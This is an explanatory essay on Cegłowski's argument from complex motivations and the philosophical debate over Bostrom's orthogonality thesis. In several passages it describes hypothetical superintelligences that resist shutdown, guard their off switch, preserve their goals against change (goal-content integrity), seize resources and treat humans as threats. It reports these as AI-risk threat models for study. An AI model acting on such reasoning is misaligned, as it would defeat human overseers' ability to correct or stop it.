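# Cegłowski's "argument from complex motivations" against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

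## What did Cegłowski argue, and what was he arguing against?

The argument from complex motivations is an objection to the idea, common in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), that a machine far cleverer than any person might pursue only one simple goal. Maciej Cegłowski, a Polish-American web developer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, made it in a talk on October 29, 2016, at Web Camp Zagreb, a technology conference in Croatia. He posted the text as *Superintelligence* (2016) on his personal site, Idle Words. He argued that a complex mind would probably have complex motivations, so a highly intelligent machine would be unlikely to devote itself to something as trivial as making paperclips. He was arguing against the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal.

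### The talk

According to the blog Boing Boing, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* prompted Cegłowski's talk. The book warns that a superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds human minds in ability, could be very hard to control. Cegłowski opened with an older fear, that the first atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire. In 1945 American physicists calculated the risk and found a satisfactory margin of safety. He said they could trust the result because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood.

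He then listed six premises that he thought Bostrom's case needed:

1. Thinking minds exist.
2. The brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, arrangement of matter.
3. The space of possible minds is large, and no physical law caps intelligence at the human level.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. An artificial mind would work, and redesign itself, at the speed of electronics.
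6. Such a mind would want to improve itself, whatever its goals were.

Anyone who accepts all six, on his account, should expect a runaway growth in machine intelligence that ends in disaster.

The six premises do not include the orthogonality thesis, although the disaster depends on something like it. By themselves, they lead to a very powerful machine, which is a threat only if it has the wrong goals. Cegłowski addresses those goals in passing. Under the sixth premise, he allows that they could be "very weird, alien goals", and after the list he reports the view that an AI's values would not resemble ours unless its designers took care to ensure it. His example is a robot built to tell jokes. It improves itself over a weekend until people who hear it die laughing, and the deaths don't matter to it because its goal is just to be funny. He called this a caricature meant to vaccinate his audience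 against the real argument.

The rest of the talk consists of objections, which Cegłowski grouped using a borrowed distinction. The inside view judges an argument on its merits, and the outside view considers what kind of people believe it and how the belief affects them. On the outside view, he considered worry about AI grandiose, close to a religion, and a distraction from present harms such as mass surveillance. On the inside view, he offered eleven arguments. Several are about whether intelligence confers power; one of his examples is that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a cat carrier. The argument from complex motivations, the sixth, is about what a superintelligence would want.

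### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom defended the thesis before the book, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), together with a companion claim about what intelligent agents would do in pursuit of their goals. Both rest on a distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants because they help to achieve something else. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return, which hardly anyone has a drive to do but which averts trouble that would get in the way of what people do want.

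Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out which steps lead to a given result, whether or not that result is worth having. A machine whose only aim was to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay would be highly intelligent in this sense if it found excellent ways to do so.

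Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more ..." He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", like the axes of a graph where every point is a possible agent.

Bostrom's "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A very unintelligent system might be unable to hold very complex motivations, which take up memory. The second exception is close to Cegłowski's subject, but Bostrom allows that complex motives may require some intelligence, whereas Cegłowski thinks that high intelligence brings complex motives with it.

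The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended a stronger version of the thesis. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* page defines strong orthogonality as the claim that an intelligent agent with an odd goal involves no extra difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. If making paperclips is a tractable problem, then a mind that wants to make them poses no further difficulty.

Both versions of the thesis concern what is logically possible rather than what is likely, and Bostrom notes that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal might be hard in practice. He also thinks a machine with a simple goal would probably be easier to build than one with humanlike values. The likelihood claim, that the AI systems people actually build may well end up with simple or arbitrary final goals, does not follow from the thesis and needs support from claims about practice, such as this one.

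The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. In the case for AI risk, the orthogonality thesis implies that we can't count on greater intelligence to make a machine kinder or wiser. Bostrom's companion claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that agents with very different final goals would have similar reasons to gather resources and remove threats to themselves. This is the source of the danger, because people are both a resource and a possible threat.

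### The argument, step by step

Cegłowski begins by restating the thesis as "even very complex beings can have simple motivations". This version mentions only simple goals, while Bostrom's also covers complicated ones, such as human welfare. That difference matters little, since a claim about nearly all goals includes the simple ones. Cegłowski also replaces intelligence with complexity, which matters more because they are different properties. A weather system, for example, is complex but doesn't plan. Using "complex" to describe both minds and motives makes the step from one to the other look more natural than it should.

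Cegłowski then describes the view he rejects. On this view, you could have a rewarding conversation about Shakespeare with the paperclip maximizer, but it would still turn your body into paperclips because your blood contains iron. You also couldn't talk it out of its values, any more than Cegłowski could persuade you that pain feels good. This description is fair to Bostrom, who lists a taste for refined culture among the things we shouldn't simply assume a superintelligence will value.

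Cegłowski says that "complex minds are likely to have complex motivations" and that this "may be part of what it even means to be intelligent." The first claim is a generalization about minds. He gives no evidence for it, though he could have cited people, who are the most intelligent creatures we know of and want many different things. The second is a tentative suggestion about the concept of intelligence. It fits poorly with the first of his eleven arguments, where he complains that nobody can define intelligence except by pointing to ourselves. If that is so, it is hard to see how anyone could know that complex motives are part of what intelligence means, unless they are included only because the humans we point to have them.

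He does not define "complex motivations" either. His argument conflicts with the thesis only if the phrase means many final goals, or final goals that change with circumstances. Many instrumental goals would not be enough, since a paperclip maximizer would have thousands of them, such as building mines, power stations and factories, all serving a single final goal. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, depends on this distinction.

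The rest of Cegłowski's argument is comedy, though some of it makes a point. He cites a scene from the animated series *Rick and Morty* in which a robot built to fetch butter asks what its purpose is, hears the answer and stares at its hands in despair. He makes the same joke when he says that AdSense, Google's advertising program, would drive itself off a cliff if it became sentient. The robot scene is not evidence, and even as an illustration it assumes what it is supposed to show, because the robot can despair of passing butter only if it already cares about something else. Whether a real mind would drop a simple goal after thinking it over is a separate and harder question.

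The last example matters more because Cegłowski uses it to draw his conclusion, though as a joke. He calls it "very likely" that the paperclip maximizer would spend its time writing poems about paperclips, or quarreling about them on Reddit, rather than destroying the universe. But without saying so, he has replaced Bostrom's machine with one that likes paperclips the way a hobbyist likes trains. Bostrom's maximizer has the goal of increasing the number of paperclips, which writing poems would not do.

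Without the jokes, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence would be a complex mind.
2. Complex minds are likely to have complex motivations.
3. So a superintelligence would be likely to have complex motivations.
4. A mind with complex motivations would not sacrifice everything else to one project.
5. So a superintelligence would be unlikely to destroy us for the sake of paperclips.

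In the talk, Cegłowski explicitly states only the second step as a premise. The first is easy to grant. He doesn't state the fourth, but without it, the conclusion isn't reassuring.

### Three readings

The passage is short enough, and loose enough, to support three different claims:

- **(a) Simple goals are impossible for a complex mind.** This takes the remark about what it means to be intelligent at full strength. A machine that wanted nothing but paperclips would fail to count as intelligent, however well it planned, much as a married man fails to count as a bachelor.
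- **(b) Simple goals are possible for a complex mind but unlikely.** This takes the word "likely" at face value.
- **(c) Complex motives would leave the machine distracted and harmless.** This is the claim behind the poems and the quarrels on Reddit.

Reading (b) fits the wording best, because Cegłowski uses "likely" in the main sentence and "may" in the remark about meaning. But he introduced the passage as an answer to a thesis about what complex beings *can* have, and only (a) would answer that thesis. An audience worried about extinction would want to hear (c). A person could accept any one of these readings and doubt the others. For instance, someone might think that a superintelligence would probably have dozens of final goals, but still fear it because concern for people was not among them.

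### The roommate

Two items later, Cegłowski makes the "argument from my roommate", which is easily confused with the argument from complex motivations. His roommate was the smartest person he had ever met, and spent his days smoking cannabis and playing the video game *World of Warcraft*. Cegłowski concludes that an intelligent agent need not be ambitious. It might never care to improve itself or conquer the galaxy, and might use its powers of persuasion only to get people to bring it brownies.

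The roommate argument attacks the sixth premise, that any AI would want to improve itself, and by extension instrumental convergence. It does not undermine the orthogonality thesis. The roommate is a fairly good example of what Bostrom had in mind, since he combined great intelligence with goals that most people would not associate with it. The roommate argument also fits awkwardly with the argument from complex motivations, in which the machine is harmless because it wants too many things to concentrate on one, not because it wants so little.

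### Tensions within the talk

The third premise in the text on Idle Words, about the size of the space of possible minds, is in tension with the argument from complex motivations. Cegłowski points out that a motorcycle is faster than a cheetah, though evolution had no direct path to it, and says there may likewise be minds that evolution could never have reached. He applies this to intelligence, speed of thought and biases, which he treats as products of our history. If motives are also products of that history, then the variety of human wants is weak evidence about a mind with a different origin. Bostrom draws the same conclusion by picturing a wide space of minds in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbors.

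Cegłowski could respond in two ways. First, he may not hold the premise that the space of possible minds is vast, since he presented it as one that Bostrom needs, though he explained it sympathetically and never disputed the size of the space. Second, even a vast space might contain no mind that combines high intelligence with a single simple want. But he would need a reason to think such minds are missing, and the example of human beings would not be enough on its own.

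The other passage concerns Hawking's cat. Cegłowski says that if the gap in intelligence is big enough, there is no guarantee that a machine could "think like a human", any more than we can think like a cat. He is doubting whether the machine could understand us well enough to manipulate us, and a mind that was bad at that might still have complex motives of its own. But writing verse, picking fights online and despairing over one's purpose are human activities, and a mind too alien to think as we do seems unlikely to take up any of them. He could drop these examples and claim only that the machine's motives would be complex and strange. That claim is consistent, but it gives no indication of what the machine would do, and it loses the examples that made the machine seem harmless.

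Near the end of the talk, he compares our understanding of the mind to seventeenth-century alchemy. Alchemists saw a rock and a piece of wood as just "substance" and had no idea how much more complex the wood was. The comparison is a good reason to distrust any neat model of a superintelligence, including one that reduces it to a single goal. It is also a reason to doubt that anyone can say how such a mind would "very likely" spend its time.

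## Does the argument refute the orthogonality thesis?

Only reading (a) of Cegłowski's argument, that a complex mind cannot have a simple final goal, contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Reading (b), that a complex mind is unlikely to have one, is compatible with the thesis.

### Likely and possible

Suppose engineers build a thousand superintelligences, and 999 of them have dozens of final goals each. Reading (b) would be correct, but this would not count against the orthogonality thesis, which is about which agents could exist. Even if all thousand had complex motives, the reason might only be that nobody had managed to build one with simple motives, and Bostrom never claimed that every kind of agent would be easy to build.

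The orthogonality thesis is so modest that it is compatible with almost any fact about the machines people build, so we can't learn much about those machines from it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a "switcheroo" between the possibility of hostile AI and its likelihood, which may lead people to overestimate the danger. Reading (b) is a fair reply to anyone who makes that switch, but it doesn't refute Bostrom's claim.

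### Bostrom's case for the thesis

Bostrom begins by warning against anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits where there are none, as when people say that a car didn't want to start. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science fiction magazine covers that showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably didn't consider whether a giant insect would find a woman attractive. Even such a monster would probably have more in common with us than an AI need have. Because it evolved, it might well care about food, injury and its young, and a member of a social species might also care about reputation. An AI need not care about any of these for their own sake.

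Cegłowski's paperclip maximizer, which writes poems and quarrels on Reddit, is open to the same objection as the magazine covers. That objection removes a reason to expect humanlike motives, but it doesn't show that a highly intelligent mind with one simple goal could exist.

The number of possible minds doesn't establish the orthogonality thesis either. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines minds that take a million bits to specify. There are 2 to the power of a million of them, so a claim that some mind has a given property has that many chances to be true. He grants that a skeptic could argue the same way for minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, while adding that such minds would be weak or badly hampered. A good argument for the thesis therefore has to rely on something special about goals.

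The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, and that some desire is needed too. Believing that it is raining makes you take an umbrella only if you want to stay dry. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything about poetry, including why people love it, without coming to want any. Greater intelligence would then not lead to richer motives just by giving the machine more knowledge, which is the most obvious way it might.

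Philosophers still dispute Hume's view, and Bostrom describes three ways in which the thesis could survive without it:

- Some beliefs might motivate by themselves, but a strong enough standing desire could override them.
- A mind might be extremely intelligent without acquiring any of the beliefs that motivate by themselves.
- Engineers might be able to build an intelligent system so alien that it has nothing like our beliefs and desires, and direct it at any goal they chose.

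The appeal to alien systems is nearly circular, since anyone who doubts that intelligence can be combined with any goal will also doubt that engineers could direct such a system at any goal. The appeal to an overriding desire is more useful against Cegłowski because it is compatible with much of what he says. A machine might pick up a hundred new motives from what it learned and still have one desire that always outweighed the others.

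Bostrom also has to answer philosophers who think some goals are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except that he doesn't care about those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, though he minds the agony as much as anyone would when Tuesday comes. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be very good at planning how to get what he wants. The example supports the claim that intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, doesn't require sensible ends. It gives less support to the claim about simple ends, since the exception for Tuesdays makes the man's preferences more complicated than ours.

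The exceptions that defenders of the thesis admit do not help Cegłowski. He needs to rule out highly intelligent minds with simple motives, but Bostrom's exception for very unintelligent systems rules out some unintelligent minds with complex motives. In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis and admits that the original is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or one that takes twenty years to check. The goal of making paperclips falls under neither exclusion.

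### MIRI's reply

In January 2017, MIRI answered the talk point by point in a reply that its *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) attributes to Matthew Graves. Graves accepts that high intelligence probably requires a complex understanding of the world and of how to get things done in it. But he sees no reason for that complexity "to spill over into the content of goals themselves".

He imagines an agent choosing between writing poetry and building a paperclip factory, which ranks the two plans by the number of paperclips it expects from each. Some invented numbers make the ranking concrete. Say the poems have a 10% chance of inspiring readers to make 1,000 paperclips, and the factory has a 50% chance of working, in which case it will make a million:

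- Poetry: 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 expected paperclips
- Factory: 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 expected paperclips

The agent builds the factory. Estimating the 50% might take a lot of knowledge about steel, labor and planning law, but the agent uses its goal only to compare the two totals. An eloquent case for poetry would change the decision only if it changed those totals. If a few good poems would charm the planning board and raise the factory's chances to 60%, they would add 100,000 expected paperclips, and the agent would write them. So a machine that wrote poems about paperclips might still have only one final goal.

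The example shows that such an agent can be described without contradiction, but not that it would work, because Graves stipulates that it is good at estimating and that it ranks plans by how many paperclips they would produce.

For a real case, he suggests imagining a corporation that tries to maximize its net present value, which is the sum of its expected future cash flows, with later ones counting for less. This one goal leads to a lot of complicated organization and planning. However, a corporation is a poor example of a complex mind with a simple goal, because the minds in it belong to people, who want wages, status, interesting work and time off. Managers sometimes put their own bonuses ahead of the firm's value, and employees sometimes refuse to do things that would be profitable. Cegłowski could cite the corporation in support of his own argument, since every complex mind in it has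 complex motivations. The example does illustrate that a simple target can organize very complicated planning, even when hardly any of the planners care about the target for its own sake.

Graves ends with five propositions he calls cruxes: if he stopped believing any of them, he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. Two concern goals. The first is that values and capability are orthogonal, so an agent can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent. The second is that human empathy, moral reasoning and restraint depend partly on specialized features of the brain that general problem-solving doesn't need, so a problem solver without empathy would be easier to build than one with it. Neither crux is about how complex an agent's goals are. A machine with fifty final goals could be powerful and have no empathy, and both cruxes would hold for it.

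### If aliens paid for paperclips

Yudkowsky's argument on Arbital comes closer to showing that a simple-minded agent would work. He asks us to suppose that aliens credibly offer a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We could work out how to make a lot of them without special difficulty. We would estimate how many paperclips each policy would produce and look for a policy with a high number, while still meeting our basic needs, such as eating. How many paperclips a policy would produce is a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on why anyone is asking. So an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake should be able to answer it as well as we could.

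The weak form of Bostrom's thesis is that, since making paperclips is a tractable problem, an agent could have making them as its goal. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to think clearly about itself. Some tasks are impossible, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. We couldn't do that however much we were paid, and an agent that wanted to do it couldn't either.

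A critic might say that complex motives are useful because a mind without curiosity would never study electromagnetism and would fall behind one that did. Yudkowsky answers that if we can see that physics would eventually lead to more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent agent can see it too, and would study physics for the sake of paperclips.

The weak point of the payment test is that the people in it have complex motives, since they want money for all sorts of reasons. Cegłowski never denied that such people could run a paperclip factory. The test counts against him only if wanting paperclips directly doesn't make an agent less intelligent. Yudkowsky says he would be wrong about that if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only because of a defect that stopped it from noticing how pointless they were and also made it less intelligent. A superintelligence motivated by money would not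 have this handicap. This is the most serious form of reading (a), and Cegłowski's despairing butter robot is a comic version of it.

The best evidence against such a handicap comes from mathematics. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to the simpler ones and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Armstrong points out that it works with any reward signal. No real computer could run AIXI, and it maximizes only the signal, not paperclips as such. But it is as capable as an agent of its kind can be, and its goal can be arbitrarily simple. According to Arbital, by early 2017 researchers also had models of agents that reason about themselves. These models also left the choice of goal open, though they still needed impossible amounts of computing power. Anyone who holds reading (a) must therefore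 claim that such designs can be made practical for some goals but not for simple ones like paperclips.

According to Armstrong, that claim implies that a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive could not design an efficient agent that wanted paperclips, and that no course of training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce one. He calls these "extraordinarily strong claims", and Cegłowski offers nothing to support them.

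Strong orthogonality is less secure. In the comments on the Arbital page, Yudkowsky suggests that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replies that 99% confidence in this is far too high. He says it would still be far too high if the bar were 50%, although he would then call the thesis "very likely". His doubts don't help Cegłowski's case, because when he imagines the thesis failing, he thinks human values are much more likely than paperclips to be the goal that a powerful agent couldn't have.

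### Changing the definition

Cegłowski could still appeal to his remark that complex motivations may be part of what "intelligent" means. If intelligence includes having varied or sensible ends, then the paperclip maximizer isn't intelligent by definition, and no experiment or theorem could show that it is.

But a definition can't make a machine less powerful. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines an agent that can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture the energy of a star, and says it makes no practical difference whether philosophers call it intelligent. Armstrong thinks "efficiency" would be a better term than "intelligence", and Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, suggest "supercapability" for the kind of ability that makes a machine dangerous. The thesis can then be stated without the word "intelligence",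 as the claim that great skill at prediction and planning can go with almost any final goal. To deny that, Cegłowski would have to argue that a machine with silly ends would also plan badly, which takes him back to the handicap that Yudkowsky described.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The definition causes more trouble if defenders of the thesis have been changing it themselves. Cegłowski complained in the talk that "general intelligence" is a slippery term, and Graves replied that he knew of no case where Bostrom's argument depended on using a word in two senses. Four years later, the philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, claimed to have found one. They reduce the standard argument for AI risk to two premises and a conclusion:

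1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but of different kinds of intelligence. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, the kind humans have and more of it. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, Bostrom's narrow sense of the word. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

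Müller and Cannon also argue that settling on one meaning of "intelligence" doesn't help. A machine with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people do. Even someone brought up to count grains of sand could think it over and stop. A machine with only instrumental intelligence might be no more dangerous than a chess program, which deals only with the board. It becomes a threat when it can reason about the world outside the game and realize, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can realize this would never ask whether winning is worth it. They imagine a much improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. They find it arbitrary that, in the usual stories, such a machine can work out that it should rob a bank to bribe its opponent but never has the thought that some things matter more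 than Go.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Robbing the bank and guarding the off switch both serve the goal of winning at Go, and he can't think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. He also thinks the machine could have ethical thoughts, since a superintelligence can consider anything that we can. It would understand that killing everyone causes suffering, but it wouldn't care, because it cares only about Go.

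Häggström agrees that the machine could also reflect on its final goal. But to revise that goal, it would need a standard for comparing goals, and the standard it has is its current goal. He allows exceptions. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy a paperclip maximizer and its paperclips unless it changed its goal to preserving ecosystems, and offer 100 quadrillion paperclips if it complied. The maximizer would accept because that would lead to more paperclips.

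Häggström's argument is stronger than Müller and Cannon's. Müller and Cannon are right that a machine able to take over the world could also think about its own goals, but their argument requires that it would change them too, and their evidence for that comes from humans. When people give up a goal on reflection, they usually do so because they care about other things. The sand counter might be lonely, bored, or ashamed of neglecting his children. A machine that wanted only one thing would have none of these reasons, so the human example assumes the complex motivations that are in dispute. Human reflection isn't very reliable either. Bales and colleagues point out that many people in history threatened large parts of humanity without changing their goals in this way.

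A related argument is that moral reasoning is part of intelligence. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, considers the view that the two depend on each other, and grants that more intelligent people should in general be better at moral reasoning. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But Dung argues that this view rests on a misunderstanding of the sense in which intelligence and goals are independent. The thesis is about what an agent wants, while skill at moral reasoning is an ability, which a con man might have without wanting to act morally.

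Häggström acknowledges a gap in his reply. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximizer could not discover that some other goal was worthier and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did so was never really a paperclip maximizer. He later conceded that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that such stable goals are possible. They might not be if three disputed claims in moral philosophy were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that such an agent must act on them once it knows them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but he doesn't claim to have disproved it. Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could hold even if some moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, because a brilliant planner might lack a faculty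 needed to understand them fully.

If the Tall Order held, it would defeat the orthogonality thesis but wouldn't make Cegłowski right about complex motivations. Every sufficiently intelligent machine would end up with the goals that morality prescribes, and those might be very simple. Häggström discusses Bostrom's example of a world where the true morality is to maximize pleasure. A superintelligence there would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

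## Does greater intelligence make simple goals less likely?

Reading (b), that a complex mind is unlikely to have a simple final goal, does contradict another of Bostrom's remarks, that it "would be easier to create an AI with simple goals" than one with humanlike values. He made the same point in his paper's conclusion about a machine that values nothing except calculating the decimals of pi, which he thought would "probably" be easier to build. If he is right, people might build a superintelligence with a simple goal first because that is the kind they know how to build.

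### Writing a goal and training one

Bostrom's remark is plausible if programmers write down the machine's goal. They can define the decimals of pi in a few lines of code, but nobody can do that for justice or happiness.

Paperclips fall somewhere in between. They are the standard example of a simple goal, but even that goal is hard to write down. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) asks whether staples would count, or C-clamps, or clips 20 nanometers long, or clips in a computer simulation. He also asks about clips that could never hold paper because the machine had already turned all the paper and all the people into clips. If only useful paperclips count, the maximizer is much less threatening.

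The developers of today's leading AI models don't write goals into them in this way. They train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers until its behavior scores well, and its dispositions come out of that process. So the ease of writing a goal down is a poor guide to how likely a machine is to have it. That likelihood depends more on which dispositions score well and which of them training finds first. Since developers train their models on human writing and reward many kinds of behavior, a mixture of motives seems at least as natural a result as a single one. As Petersen notes, evolution did something similar with us by rewarding eating, mating and so on rather than reproduction itself.

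This is a better case for reading (b) than Cegłowski's own, but it depends on how people make machines, and a much less intelligent system trained in the same way might have mixed motives too. Cegłowski claimed that complex motives come with a complex mind, so he needs a reason to think that greater intelligence itself makes simple goals less likely.

### Would a mind think its way out of a simple goal?

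The despairing butter robot suggests one such reason. A sufficiently intelligent mind might ask what its goal was for, find no good answer and give the goal up. Arbital describes a version of this view, in which an AI built to make paperclips reflects on its goal, rejects it as stupid and comes to value all sapient life.

Bostrom's answer is goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent them from changing. It would still revise its instrumental goals whenever it learned something useful.

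On Arbital, Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with Gandhi, who doesn't want people to be murdered. Suppose someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill. If he knows what it does, he will refuse, because he expects that he would then murder people, which he now regards as bad. A paperclip maximizer would similarly refuse to start caring about sapient life, because its future self would make fewer paperclips.

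This is a strong reply to the butter robot. A machine might discover that it wants paperclips only because of an accident in its training, but that discovery wouldn't give it a reason to want anything else. Similarly, parents don't stop loving their children when they learn that their love is a product of evolution.

However, goal-content integrity protects complex goals just as well as simple ones. A machine that finished training with fifty final goals would have a reason to keep all fifty. The Gandhi example also depends on his knowing what the pill does. A mind that changes a little with everything it learns might never face such a clear choice, and might fail to preserve its goals even if it wanted to. Yudkowsky accepts that the orthogonality thesis would be in doubt if agents found it especially hard to preserve any goal except kindness to sapient life.

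Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals:

- Other agents might refuse to deal with it unless they could trust it. It could then adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal, and let them verify that it had done so.
- Others might care what its goals are, and it might want to satisfy or frustrate them. Häggström's paperclip maximizer, which agrees to preserve ecosystems in return for more paperclips, is an example.
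- It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Storing or processing part of its goals might cost more than it was worth, if that part was very unlikely to affect any decision. The agent would have a reason to delete it.

These exceptions can make goals either more complex or simpler. A paperclip maximizer living among equals might need their trust, which could give it a second final goal. A machine that cared about the design of postage stamps, among many other things, might drop that concern to save storage if it expected never to see another stamp. Unlike the robot, neither machine decides that its goal is pointless.

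Bostrom suggests that we often let our final goals drift because we don't know precisely what they are. Someone deciding to have a child, for example, may not yet value the child for its own sake but expect to later. A machine with goals as vague as ours might also change them as it worked out what they were.

### Goals that a machine has to learn

Petersen builds his argument on this vagueness. Nobody can write out a complex final goal in full, so a machine would have to learn it, as Bostrom agrees. But learning requires a standard of correctness. A paperclip maximizer can learn whether mining ore is a good instrumental goal by checking whether it leads to more paperclips. Revising a final goal raises the difficulty Häggström described. Any standard the machine checked the goal against would be its real final goal, and a change made without a standard would be arbitrary.

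Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, and replies that people seem to learn final goals all the time. When Dickens's Scrooge comes to value warmth and cheer more than money, we think his values have changed and he is better for it. Even if he always wanted happiness and has just found a better way to get it, happiness is such a vague goal that deciding what it consists of is partly a choice of ends. Petersen thinks coherence guides this choice. People try to make their aims and beliefs fit together, and this standard is too formal to be a goal itself. For example, a machine with an incoherent goal that both required and prohibited paperclips shorter than 20 nanometers would have to resolve the conflict.

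Petersen then argues that coherence leads to ethics, starting with Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a woman with the same indifference, Hortense, who schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on the day and cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Bostrom said that someone like this could be an excellent planner. Petersen answers that Hortense changes her final goals twice a week, which violates Bostrom's own principle of goal-content integrity.

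On this view, a coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves. For software that can copy and split itself, the line between a future self and a descendant is not sharp. Petersen extends the argument backward to the designers who gave the machine its goal. A machine still working out what "paperclip" meant would consider why its designers wanted paperclips and conclude that they wanted useful ones. The designers' goals are connected to other people's, and a machine that tried to make everyone's goals cohere would be doing something very like ethical reasoning.

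The step back to a machine's predecessors is the weakest. A machine has a reason to give its successors its own goals, because the successors will act on those goals. It doesn't have the same reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. Its predecessors' intentions could help it interpret a vague goal, but only if it already wanted to interpret the goal as they meant it.

A bigger problem for reading (b) is that Petersen's argument applies only to machines whose goals are complex enough to need to be learned, so it can't show that most machines will have complex goals. He admits that engineers might specify a paperclip precisely by its alloy, shape and size, and that if wanting more of those could drive a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble."

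Petersen is slightly inclined to think that a superintelligence couldn't have a simple goal. He suggests that the means available to an agent may partly determine what its goal is, so a superintelligence's huge range of means would make its goal complex. This is a more careful version of Cegłowski's remark that complex motivations may be part of what it means to be intelligent. But it counts complicated means as part of the goal, which Graves rejected with his example of the paperclip factory.

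Petersen gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. If his argument is sound, a machine with a complex goal would have humane motives, since it would take account of what people want. Those motives need not be humanlike, because the machine could respect our wish for company or salty snacks without wanting either.

### Do values change along with beliefs?

Petersen also wonders whether there is a sharp line between beliefs and desires. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor has argued that minds don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same. She rejects both strong orthogonality and the opposite extreme, that all final goals converge on one point as intelligence increases. Her "obliqueness thesis" is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents value the same things.

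One of her arguments is mathematical. In standard decision theory, an agent scores an option by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value and adding the results. You can raise a probability and lower the corresponding value without changing what the agent does. Suppose Ann thinks rain and sunshine are equally likely, and carrying an umbrella is worth 6 to her in rain and −2 in sunshine. Bob thinks rain is twice as likely as sunshine, but everything that happens in rain matters half as much to him:

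- Ann: 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × (−2) = 2
- Bob: 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × (−2) = 4/3

Every option scores two-thirds as much for Bob as for Ann, so they always make the same choice. An observer couldn't tell how much of the choice came from beliefs and how much from values. Since intelligence changes beliefs, Taylor thinks it is unlikely to leave values unchanged. She considers this one of her weaker arguments, and it has a gap, because a machine might store its beliefs and values separately even if its behavior didn't reveal which was which.

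Taylor's argument from changing concepts is better. An agent has to express its goals in terms of what it thinks exists, and it may revise those terms as it learns. She suggests that "paperclip" is a natural concept for a mind of roughly human intelligence but an awkward one for a mind that thinks in terms of more fundamental physics. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent might translate its old goal into its new concepts. Taylor thinks nobody has found a satisfactory way to do this.

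People learned about atoms and can still recognize a paperclip, so the problem can't be severe in ordinary cases. It would be worse for a maximizer, which would have a reason to search every borderline case for the thing that takes the fewest resources to make and still counts as a paperclip. If Taylor is right, strong orthogonality is false, because some goals would be harder than others to combine with great intelligence.

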